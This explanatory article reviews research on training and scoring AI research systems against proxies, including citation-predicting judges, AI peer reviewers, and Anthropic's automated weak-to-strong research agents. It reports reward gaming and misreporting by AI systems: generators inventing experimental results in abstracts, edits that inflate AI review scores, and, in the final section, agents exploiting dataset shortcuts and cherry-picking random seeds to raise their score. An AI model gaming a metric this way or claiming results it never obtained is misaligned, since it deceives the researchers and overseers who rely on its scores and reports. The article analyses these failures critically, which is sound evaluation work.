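The result for 2025 papers is good evidence that the judge did not just memorize famous papers. However, the citation counts date from July 2026, when even the oldest of these papers were only about 19 months old. An idea that needed many decades of development, as Copernicus's did, would count as the worse one.

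The reviewer-score result comes from an easy test. Tong and colleagues removed papers on which reviewers disagreed, then compared submissions from the top tenth with those from the bottom tenth. The median score gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A judge that can tell these papers apart may still be poor at choosing between two borderline ones.

A judge could also do well by recognizing famous authors or popular topics. To test this, Tong and colleagues built pairs that shared an author and pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 points, so the judge had learned something beyond these cues. But it still uses them when they are available. In one example, it correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would get more citations than a paper on extracting information from text, partly because of Google's "institutional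 and brand influence". That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but it doesn't help a researcher choose an idea.

### Rewarding a model for winning comparisons

The second model, which we can call the generator, reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. For each paper it writes a group of G ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and the reward for idea i is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

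rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j), summed over all j ≠ i,

where s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j, and 0 otherwise. Tong and colleagues used groups of eight, which makes 28 comparisons. An idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then makes the generator more likely to write ideas like the winners.

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, regardless of the ideas' quality. Because the reward therefore cannot show whether the generator is improving, Tong and colleagues evaluated it separately. They had the trained generator and its base model each propose a follow-up to each of 200 papers. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then voted on which idea would get more citations. The larger of two trained generators beat its base model 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on papers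 published after those used in training. Against ideas written by the three voting models, it won 54.2% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the base model.

Most of the generator's improvement did not depend on the citation record. Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on the citation pairs, and that generator won 73.0% of its comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from no improvement. The untrained judge therefore accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained, and the citation data for the other 8.5. On the later papers, the citation data added 12.5 points. The generator seems to have learned mainly to produce the sound that language models already associate with highly cited papers, with a smaller contribution from real citations.

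The evaluation has the same weakness. The three evaluators had to decide which paper "has a higher citation count", using the same prompt as the judge that assigned rewards. Tong and colleagues report that the evaluators' majority vote was correct for 84.4% of real pairs, but those were pairs of finished papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of language models' judgments varies substantially between tasks, and that developers need to check those judgments against human ones. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on language models for the evaluation, and that without experiments it may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

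### Five citation classes and a fixed goal

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) objects that a judge comparing papers with different goals may learn which topics are popular, or how successful papers phrase their results. Its reward model instead takes a research goal together with an idea for achieving it. The generator is given the goal and must supply the idea, so it cannot raise its score by switching to a more popular problem.

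Kale and colleagues used about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. A language model extracted the goal and the idea from each paper and was instructed to leave out results. They divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five classes, from at most 0.32 citations a year to at least 40. Their reward model put 48.0% of test papers in the right class and 90.6% within one class of it. Guessing would put about 20% in the right class, and GPT-5, which wasn't trained for the task, put 27.7% there.

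The goal still explains a good part of this. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 34.5% accuracy from the goal alone and 36.2% from the goal and the idea together. A language model can probably learn more from the idea than this classifier can. But if the reward mostly reflects the goal, it gives the generator little guidance, because every idea written for that goal gets nearly the same score.

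Kale and colleagues trained the reward model on one half of the papers and the generator on the other half. This split keeps the generator from benefiting from papers that the reward model has memorized, but it does not protect against errors the reward model makes on papers in general. For example, a reward model that overrates long lists of components will overrate them in new papers too.

They first trained the generator to imitate the ideas in real papers, then trained it by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Three OpenAI models evaluated each generated idea against the idea in the original paper. The "impact rate" is the share of generated ideas that an evaluator considered at least comparable to the original in expected scientific contribution.

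| Evaluator | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators preferred the final model, so the improvement is unlikely to come from one evaluator's biases. But they disagree about how good its ideas are. Depending on the evaluator, either a fifth or four-fifths match published work.

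The ideas also succeeded mostly against papers with few citations. Kale and colleagues report a second score that weights each success from 1, for papers in the lowest citation class, to 5, for those in the highest. Dividing this score by the impact rate gives an average weight of about 1.5 for the final model's successes, compared with 2.9 for all the test papers. The instructions may partly explain this, because the evaluators knew each paper's citation class and had to apply a higher standard to ideas competing with highly cited papers.

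### From predicting citations to optimizing them

Both reward models learned from finished papers. Researchers have normally run an experiment before they report that a method reduced errors, but a generator can write the same sentence without one. One sample idea from Tong and colleagues' trained generator is a financial reasoning system called MarketFlow, which, according to the abstract, "reduces reasoning errors compared to static models". Nobody had built MarketFlow or the benchmark on which it was supposedly tested.

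The base model already invented results, and the prompt asked for an abstract like one in a typical academic paper, so training did not create the problem. But a judge that sees only the abstract cannot penalize an invented result and may well reward one.

Removing results from the training text does not fully stop a model from claiming results for the ideas it proposes. Kale and colleagues also told their generator not to discuss outcomes or use phrases such as "state-of-the-art". But one of its sample ideas, for detecting faked faces, claims "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", and their analysis presents the idea as impactful. The base model's idea for the same goal makes no such claim. One example is not enough to show that reinforcement learning made these claims more common, but counting them before and after training would be an easy way to check.

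The judge is also likely to be less accurate during training than on the test pairs. The papers in each test pair differed by at least 32 citations, while eight follow-ups that one model writes to the same paper may have nearly equal prospects. The judge must still pick a winner, so small differences in wording could decide much of the reward. The evaluators' explanations suggest that presentation and fashion affect which ideas they prefer. Gemini 3 Pro preferred one of the trained generator's ideas partly because it was "better-branded", and GLM-5 preferred another partly for its "alignment with current research trends", a preference that could crowd research into popular topics.

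Gao and colleagues could see real performance peak and then fall because they had a gold reward model to compare with the proxy. Neither citation project has an equivalent, so we can't tell from a win rate of 81.5% whether more training would make the ideas better or worse.

### Citations as a community's verdict

Tong and colleagues defend citations as a "community verdict" that emerges from long-term interactions among researchers. They cite the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges rather than one person's preferences. Citations also have a practical advantage, since they already exist for millions of papers, while expert ratings are expensive and reflect the views of a few individuals. Kale and colleagues add that most systems for generating ideas optimize novelty, clarity or feasibility, which a reader can rate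 immediately. Citations at least record that other researchers used the work in some way.

There is a reasonable case for preferring citations to first impressions, but a citation is not necessarily a judgment of quality. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, not for relevance or validity. It notes that even Eugene Garfield, founder of the Science Citation Index, said citations reflect a source's "utility" rather than its quality.

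Citation counts are an unreliable guide to whether a paper's findings are true. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) found that papers with more citations were less likely to hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. It used three large replication projects, with success rates of 39% in psychology, 61% of 18 studies in economics and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*, according to *Pandora's Box*. The analysis covered 80 replication studies, and papers that failed received on average 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, according to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’*. In *Nature* and *Science* the difference was 38 to 44 a year, but this compares only eight failures with 13 successes, so a few heavily cited papers could have a large effect.

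The difference did not shrink after the failed replications appeared, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* reports the researchers' suggestion that journals may apply lower standards to interesting results. If so, top journals would publish some papers because they are surprising and others because they are solid, and the surprising ones would be cited more. Journals' choices could produce that pattern even if interesting ideas in general were no less likely to be true, so we should not assume that a model trained on preprints will learn to prefer false claims.

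Other studies do not find that citations favor unreliable work. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes that citations in psychology do not predict replicability either way. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* quotes a 2020 analysis that found failed papers "circulate through the literature as quickly as replicating papers". Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, challenge the claim that failed replications do not affect citations. Across 228 papers that had failed to replicate, they estimated that the published failure was associated with an average 14% decline in citations over 14 years, and the effect grew with time.

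The community seems to correct itself, but slowly and only in part. Even after the decline, these papers kept about 86% of the citations they would otherwise have received. Often no correction happens because nobody has checked the result. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* looked for replications of 89 highly cited studies and found eligible ones for only 24.

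The evidence is therefore split between a negative relationship and none. Even if there is no relationship, rewarding a model for predicted citations would not push it toward true claims. But these studies cover psychology, economics and medicine, while the two citation-trained systems learned mostly from physics and computer science. A citation to a computing method often means someone used it, so citations may be a better sign of whether work holds up in computer science.

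### What happens when people carry out the ideas

The best evidence on whether promising ideas lead to good research comes from *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated ideas from a language model above those of human researchers. In the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, without knowing whether it came from a person or from an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

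| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but the final difference was not statistically significant with only 19 human and 24 AI projects. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but it does not show that the AI ideas were worse.

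The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, they often assumed an idea would work. One wrote that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards they could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, lacked proper baselines or cost too much to run. Reviewers had also given some AI ideas credit for ambitious plans. One plan, which impressed a reviewer, was to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the rater to save time and money. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a human evaluation in this way. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

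The most worrying result for a developer who wants to use idea ratings as a reward is that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI-generated ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so an optimizer that selected the ideas rated most exciting before execution would have tended to choose ones rated less exciting afterward.

The experiment covered only new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. The citation-trained generators might also do better, since their reward models were trained on papers whose experiments were complete. We could test this by repeating the experiment with ideas from a trained generator and its base model. The original took more than 4,000 hours of expert work. Research agents can now run many machine learning experiments, which would make a larger trial feasible, although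 reviewers would need to check that the agents had implemented the ideas faithfully. Si and colleagues suggest using such results to train reward models that predict whether an idea will work. A model trained this way would still be a proxy, but an invented result in an abstract would no longer count as a success in its training data.

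## Papers optimized for reviewer scores and AI judges

A finished paper gives a judge more evidence than an idea does, because someone has run the experiments. But reviewers mostly see the paper's account of those experiments. An agent that writes papers for high scores can improve either the research or the account, and improving the account usually takes less effort.

### How the AI Scientist's judge scores papers

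The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist with researchers at several universities. The system's AI judge reads the text of a paper and follows the review guidelines of the NeurIPS conference. It rates soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It does not search the literature or look at the experiment logs.

In the first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), the judge agreed with the conference's decision on 70% of 500 ICLR papers, compared with 73% for human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. Conferences reject most papers, so agreement at these rates is weak evidence of good judgment. The counts from the NeurIPS experiment imply that a committee that rejected every paper would also have been right 73% of the time.

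Balanced accuracy corrects for this. The later version, which Yamada and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2026, matched human reviewers on that measure for papers from 2025. It did slightly better (0.69) on older papers, which its language model may have seen in training. A flaw in the test may help the judge, since the accepted papers were final versions, which authors could revise after review, while the rejected papers were original submissions.

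The judge's leniency also depends heavily on its instructions. Yamada and colleagues tried adding a line telling it what to do when uncertain.

| Judge | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no extra instruction | 45% | 15% |
| AI judge, accept when uncertain | 88% | 0% |
| AI judge, reject when uncertain | 18% | 41% |
| Human reviewers (NeurIPS) | 17% | 52% |

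The first and third versions have almost the same balanced accuracy, but they would filter an agent's output very differently. If an agent wrote 100 papers and 10 deserved acceptance, the judge with no extra instruction would pass about 49, of which 17% would deserve it. The stricter version would pass about 22, of which 27% would deserve it. Yamada and colleagues kept the more lenient instructions.

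Yamada and colleagues used the judge mainly to compare versions of their system, the AI Scientist. A separate language model chooses which experiments to continue, based on results, training behavior and plot quality. Papers scored higher when the AI Scientist ran on newer language models or had more computing power for experiments. They take this as a strong sign that future versions will be much more capable.

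The judge's accuracy on human papers does not establish that the trend is real. Newer models might do better research, or they might write in a way that the judge prefers. It is some reassurance that when the team read papers by four older models, they ranked the same two models highest as the judge did.

### What the workshop reviewers missed

In 2025 the team submitted three generated papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organizers' permission. People chose these three from a pool of 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts, but did not edit them. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers at the workshop came from an AI system, but not which ones.

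One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

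The successful paper tested whether a change to the training of a neural network would help it solve new kinds of arithmetic expressions, and reported that it did not. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. A network could get those right from memory, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the change helped with new expressions.

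Neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues reprint mentions this overlap. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 also described the method as acting on the network's hidden states (its internal memory), but the code applied it to the inputs. The paper's wording was unclear on this point. Both problems are hard to spot without the code, for human reviewers and for an AI judge that reads only the text.

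With its usual conference instructions, the AI judge rated all three papers below the acceptance threshold. After the team adjusted the instructions for a workshop, the judge passed only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. This is weak evidence of agreement, since picking one of the three at random would have matched the reviewers a third of the time. Yamada and colleagues advise readers to treat the generated papers as hints of ideas worth following up rather than take them at face value.

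### Rewording an abstract to raise its score

If a score depends on how an author describes the research, rewording the description can change the score even when the research stays the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* by rewording only each paper's abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. Their program used hill-climbing to search for wordings that an AI judge rated more highly.

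One study tested three approaches: rephrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. The main results cover 80 rejected papers, 40 written by humans for ICLR and 40 by AI systems for Agents4Science, a conference for AI-generated research.

Li and colleagues collected eight AI reviews of each paper before and after rewording. With the best of the three approaches for each paper, the average rating rose for over 60% of papers, and the rise was statistically significant for about 38%. The 60% figure is weak evidence, because even if rewording did nothing, the average would rise about half the time with one approach, ignoring ties, and more often with the best of three. But chance would produce a significant rise in at most about 15% of papers, so the 38% is good evidence of a real effect.

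Among papers whose ratings rose significantly, the average gain was 1.31 points on a ten-point scale when Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the judge and 0.88 points with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini. If ratings did not change for the other papers, where the attempt failed, the average gain across all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT.

The success rate was above 50% for papers that the judge had clearly rejected and below 30% for borderline papers. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, since a paper with unluckily low ratings the first time will tend to get higher ones the second time. The marks for soundness and contribution rose more than the mark for presentation, although the experiments were the same. The gains carried over to other judges and review instructions, but less often.

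Longer papers were harder to influence. Li and colleagues tested the second approach on 20 *Nature Communications* papers, whose abstracts made up about 1.5% of the text. It succeeded for four papers with Gemini and one with GPT.

Li and colleagues assume that the changes leave a paper's scientific merit untouched, but they did not test this on human readers. A new abstract that explains the problem better might deserve a slightly higher mark for presentation, and an exaggerated one changes what the paper claims. The strongest case is the first approach, where a language model checked that the meaning stayed the same. This approach also worked, but less often than writing a new abstract. The judges were small models that Li and colleagues set up themselves, so a conference's own system might be harder or easier to influence.

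*Review Arcade* (2026) similarly found that automated superficial edits raised the overall AI score for 36% of papers. It also found that AI scores correlated with human scores about as well as two humans' scores correlated with each other, but warns that this agreement may not last once authors start writing for the AI.

An author who deliberately searches for revisions that raise an AI judge's score causes an adversarial Goodhart effect. A research pipeline that revises each draft until an AI judge rates it highly enough runs much the same search, even if nobody intends to deceive. For a conference paper, the search took Li and colleagues about five minutes and cost about a dollar, far less than another round of experiments.

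### When claims arrive faster than reviewers can check them

Human reviewers also rely on appearances when they have no time to check. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* models how this affects the connection between scores and truth. Let T be the true value of a paper and S its score. A reviewer who checks the paper's claims learns T. A reviewer who relies on cheap signals sees T + Δ, where Δ is an error unrelated to T. If q is the probability that reviewers check, the model sets

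S = T + (1 − q)Δ.

The correlation between score and truth, which the paper calls truth-coupling, is then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r),

where r is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of T. Scores track truth less well when reviewers check less often (low q) or when cheap signals are noisy compared with the real differences between papers (high r).

The probability of checking depends on the number of claims R, the effort C needed to settle one claim, and the total effort B that reviewers can provide:

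q = B / (R × C), or 1 if there is enough effort to check everything.

Suppose a conference's reviewers can thoroughly check 500 papers, each with one main claim, and r = 5.

| Papers submitted | Share checked (q) | Truth-coupling (ρ) | ρ if each paper is fully checked or not checked at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
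| 10,000 | 5% | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The model's formula for S blends a checked and an unchecked judgment in every score, but the paper's description suggests that reviewers check some papers and skip others. The last column corrects for this by replacing (1 − q)² with (1 − q), which makes coupling fall faster at first.

In this example ρ never drops below 0.41, because even unchecked judgments contain some information. But r may rise above 5. It increases if authors try many versions of an experiment and report the best, because the errors in low-effort signals grow. It also increases as a field matures and real improvements get smaller, because the variance of T shrinks.

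The second part of the model concerns authors. A researcher spends a share e of their effort on work that would survive checking and the rest on making the paper look good. Their payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e),

where f is the return on careful work, which diminishes as e grows, and γ is the return on appearances when nobody checks. The best choice is normally the point where a little more effort on either activity would pay equally, f′(e) = (1 − q)γ. But if

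(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0),

even the first bit of careful work pays no better than polishing the paper, and the best choice is e = 0. The paper calls this incentive collapse.

For example, let f(e) = 2e − e², so f′(e) = 2 − 2e. If reviewers check half the papers and γ = 2, the researcher puts half their effort into careful work. If submissions double and reviewers can check only a quarter of them, the share of effort going into careful work falls to a quarter. If AI writing tools then raise γ to 3, the right-hand side of the first condition is 2.25, which is more than f′(0) = 2, so the researcher stops doing careful work.

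The collapse condition does not contain r, so a conference could meet it while its scores still seem reliable. The paper overstates its result when it calls collapse a mathematical inevitability if reviewing capacity stays fixed while claims multiply. The model assumes that every hour of polishing helps equally. If each extra hour helped less than the last, some careful work would be worthwhile in more cases. The model also leaves out researchers' own wish to be right, and nobody has estimated its quantities for a real conference.

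The model does show a weakness in training AI judges to match human scores. If human scores have a correlation of 0.67 with truth, a judge that reproduces them perfectly will have the same correlation and make the same mistakes. The paper cites some evidence that AI judges miss what checking would catch. In controlled tests by Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych (who also co-wrote this paper), automatic reviewers were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning. The paper recommends using AI to run checks instead of predicting scores, which would increase B.

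### What an AI reviewer should check

More checking improves decisions only if the checks are informative about a paper's value. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that connect research quality to signals a machine can detect, such as whether the analysis was preregistered or whether a result survives changes to the analysis. She argues that researchers have not justified these signals as general measures of scientific value.

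Hullman's argument depends on a distinction between two uses of AI. Integrity filtering looks for basic failures, such as plagiarism, fake citations or code that does not reproduce the reported numbers. These checks can show that a paper has a problem, but not that it is good. Epistemic filtering uses signals to rank papers by scientific merit. Hullman thinks developers often move from integrity filtering to epistemic filtering without defending the step.

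If a test reruns a study's analysis in 100 reasonable ways and finds the same result in 80, that does not mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true. Someone chose the 100 analyses rather than sampling them at random, and experts disagree about which ones belong. The analyses can also all repeat the same error, as replications can. A conference that rewarded this kind of consistency would also discourage work on methods that bring large gains in some settings and none in others. Hullman suggests that early research on language models might have suffered under such a rule.

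The problem remains even when people make the final decision, because busy reviewers tend to rely on software warnings. Hullman therefore asks developers to state which property of a paper a signal is meant to measure, which decision it should inform, and how authors might respond to it.

Joachim Baumann and colleagues have called for a moratorium on AI-generated reviews until tests show, among other things, that authors cannot game them. Hullman, who does not want to ban AI from peer review, replies that no reviewer relying on proxies could pass such a test. That applies to human reviewers too, so the useful comparison is how much each kind of review worsens when authors optimize for it. Li and colleagues measured this for AI judges but not for human reviewers.

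### AI reviews already in use

The practical case for AI review is that human attention is scarce at conferences as large as ICLR. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) cites a survey of 11,800 researchers in which only 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they got. Its randomized study at ICLR 2025 tested an AI system that commented on reviewers' drafts, for example when a criticism was vague. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, and the later discussions between authors and reviewers were longer. These results support using AI to help reviewers write more clearly, but they do not show that reviewers' decisions improved.

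The AAAI conference has made AI-written reviews an official part of its first review stage. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including one of AAAI's 2026 pilot, in which researchers found AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews in some respects, particularly technical accuracy and suggestions for improvement.

Other conferences have stricter rules. In 2025, NeurIPS prohibited reviewers from sharing submissions with language models but allowed them to use the models for background reading and to polish their language. In 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the content of their reviews.

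Many ICLR reviewers let a model write most of their review. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, classified 21% of the 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated and 43% as fully human. The rest showed some AI editing, mostly light. Such detectors make mistakes, so the exact shares are uncertain. If the 21% is right and the fully AI-generated reviews were spread randomly across papers, about six in ten papers received at least one.

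A single AI review has limited influence. If rewording an abstract raised the AI's rating by 1.31 points, and that was one of four ratings, the paper's average would rise by about a third of a point. That could still decide a borderline case, especially if the area chair accepts the review without questioning it.

For 2026, ICML asks authors and reviewers whether they want no use of language models in reviewing or limited use, such as help with understanding a paper, and matches them accordingly. Reviewers remain responsible for what they write. ICML also offers authors AI feedback before the deadline and punishes attempts to manipulate reviews with instructions hidden in a paper. It can reject an offender's other submissions, and those of coauthors, without review. Rewording an abstract involves no hidden instructions, however, and Li and colleagues point out that it is hard to distinguish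 from ordinary editing.

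## Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment with research agents

Some research problems have numerical results that a program can check, so developers can judge an agent's work without relying on how well it writes. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on one such problem, in which its research agents scored far higher than two human researchers. The agents' best method also worked on new tasks. But the agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and another of their better methods made no measurable difference to a production model.

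### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Developers train language models partly on human judgments of their answers. This may stop working if models become much more capable than the people judging them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human. The small, "weak" model labels a set of examples, some incorrectly. Researchers then train a larger, "strong" model on those labels and test whether it becomes more accurate than the weak model.

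The strong model could learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. But it has usually learned a lot about the task in earlier training, so the labels may only need to show it which task to perform. For example, a model that has read thousands of film reviews might learn from imperfect labels that it should separate positive reviews from negative ones, and do so more accurately than its teacher.

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

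PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were particularly poor for reward modeling, where the model has to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

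Even a PGR of 1 would not show that people can supervise models smarter than themselves. Burns and colleagues point out that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate the errors of weak ones. Today's models have also seen many examples of human-level work in training, which may make human-level abilities easier to draw out than superhuman ones. PGR is therefore a proxy for the researchers' goal of finding a method that works in general, including with human teachers.

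### Nine agents and 800 hours

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents' task was to find training methods with a high PGR. The teacher and student were open Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively, small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. On the main dataset, the student had to pick the better response in each pair of chat responses, much like the reward modeling task that had produced poor results in 2023.

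Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, such as training only on the labels the teacher was most confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23.

The team then started nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment but had the code for the existing methods and could read the other agents' findings and copy their code. The team gave each agent a different research direction, kept short and vague, such as "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). When the agents had no assigned directions, their ideas soon became alike, and they reached a PGR of a little under 0.7.

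Wen and colleagues removed all the true labels from the agents' environments. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions for the test questions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. The agents could submit predictions an unlimited number of times.

After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This comparison favors the agents in some ways. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and put in far more hours. The 0.97 is also the highest of many scores on the same test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions essentially made their test set a validation set. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks until the end.

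Luck cannot explain most of the improvement, though. Suppose the test has 2,000 questions, the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A score near the ceiling then has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or 0.045 in PGR. If an agent tried 1,000 equally good methods with independent errors, the highest score would be about 0.14 too high by chance. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is about five times as large.

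Many of the methods were also sensible. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's own internal representation of the data. A third, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for being confident and for giving the same verdict when the two responses were swapped, which requires no labels.

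Wen and colleagues had expected many of these directions to fail. They checked whether the agents were just piling up tricks that suited one dataset. The methods became more complicated at first, but later the PGR kept rising while the methods' complexity hardly changed.

### Mathematics, coding and a production model

It is better to test a method on data that played no part in the search. The chat test set included questions from two collections that the training data did not use, and the agents' methods did well on these too. But the agents had received scores on this data throughout the search, so it was not an independent check.

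Wen and colleagues therefore took two of the methods to new tasks, in which the student judged whether a mathematical answer or code was correct. They let themselves adjust each method's settings but not add or remove components. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the second reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. The human-tuned methods mostly scored around 0.2 on these tasks.

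The best method's result is the strongest evidence that the agents found a real improvement, since a method that was merely lucky on the chat questions should not do this well in mathematics. The adjusted settings may have raised the scores somewhat. The second method failed on code because it relied heavily on the strong model's own predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

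The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training tools and a dataset about the helpfulness of chat responses. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

To see what went wrong, it helps to know how this method works. It treats each of the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence and combines it with the strong model's own opinion, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. Then

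P(A is better) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73,

so the method overrules the teacher and trains the student to lean toward A. It then uses the student's predictions to improve its estimate of the teacher's errors, and repeats the process.

If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the same calculation yields 0.42, so the teacher's label stands. Wen and colleagues report a similar problem in production, where the untrained model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they did not draw out what the model knew, because they asked it only for a single letter, A or B. They did not try letting it reason first. They also see the result as a sign that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents found them.

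The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its headline that the results "vanished in production" and, like Anthropic's announcement, describes the method tested there as the agents' best. According to the technical report, that method had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the best method would do in production. It is also a weak basis for concluding that the agents' methods fail on large models in general, because it tested one idea with one simple way of reading the model's preferences.

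Results on small models may also be a poor guide to results on larger ones. Wen and colleagues note that ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that searched only on small models would have discarded these ideas.

### Shortcuts, lucky seeds and leaked labels

The researchers had worked hard to make the datasets difficult to exploit. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that the student could not use difficulty to guess whether a solution was correct. The agents still found patterns that revealed the answers.

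In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. In coding, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models so that no one model's style would dominate. An agent learned to group the solutions by the model that had probably written them, and some groups contained more correct solutions than others. Agents also wrote tests and ran the code, which let them check solutions without relying on either model. Because of these shortcuts, the team used only the chat data for the main search and kept the other two datasets to check the results.

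Whether running the code is cheating depends on the goal. If the goal were only to sort good code from bad, running it would be an excellent idea. But the researchers wanted to learn how to train a model when nobody can check the answers directly, and a method that depends on checking them doesn't help with that.

Other tricks exploited the scoring. A random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method gives slightly different models with different seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the highest score, trained new models on its answers, and repeated the process. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 30 will be about 0.10 above average. Some of that gain is luck on particular test questions, which the new models can inherit. The luck can accumulate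 over several rounds, which is a form of adaptive overfitting.

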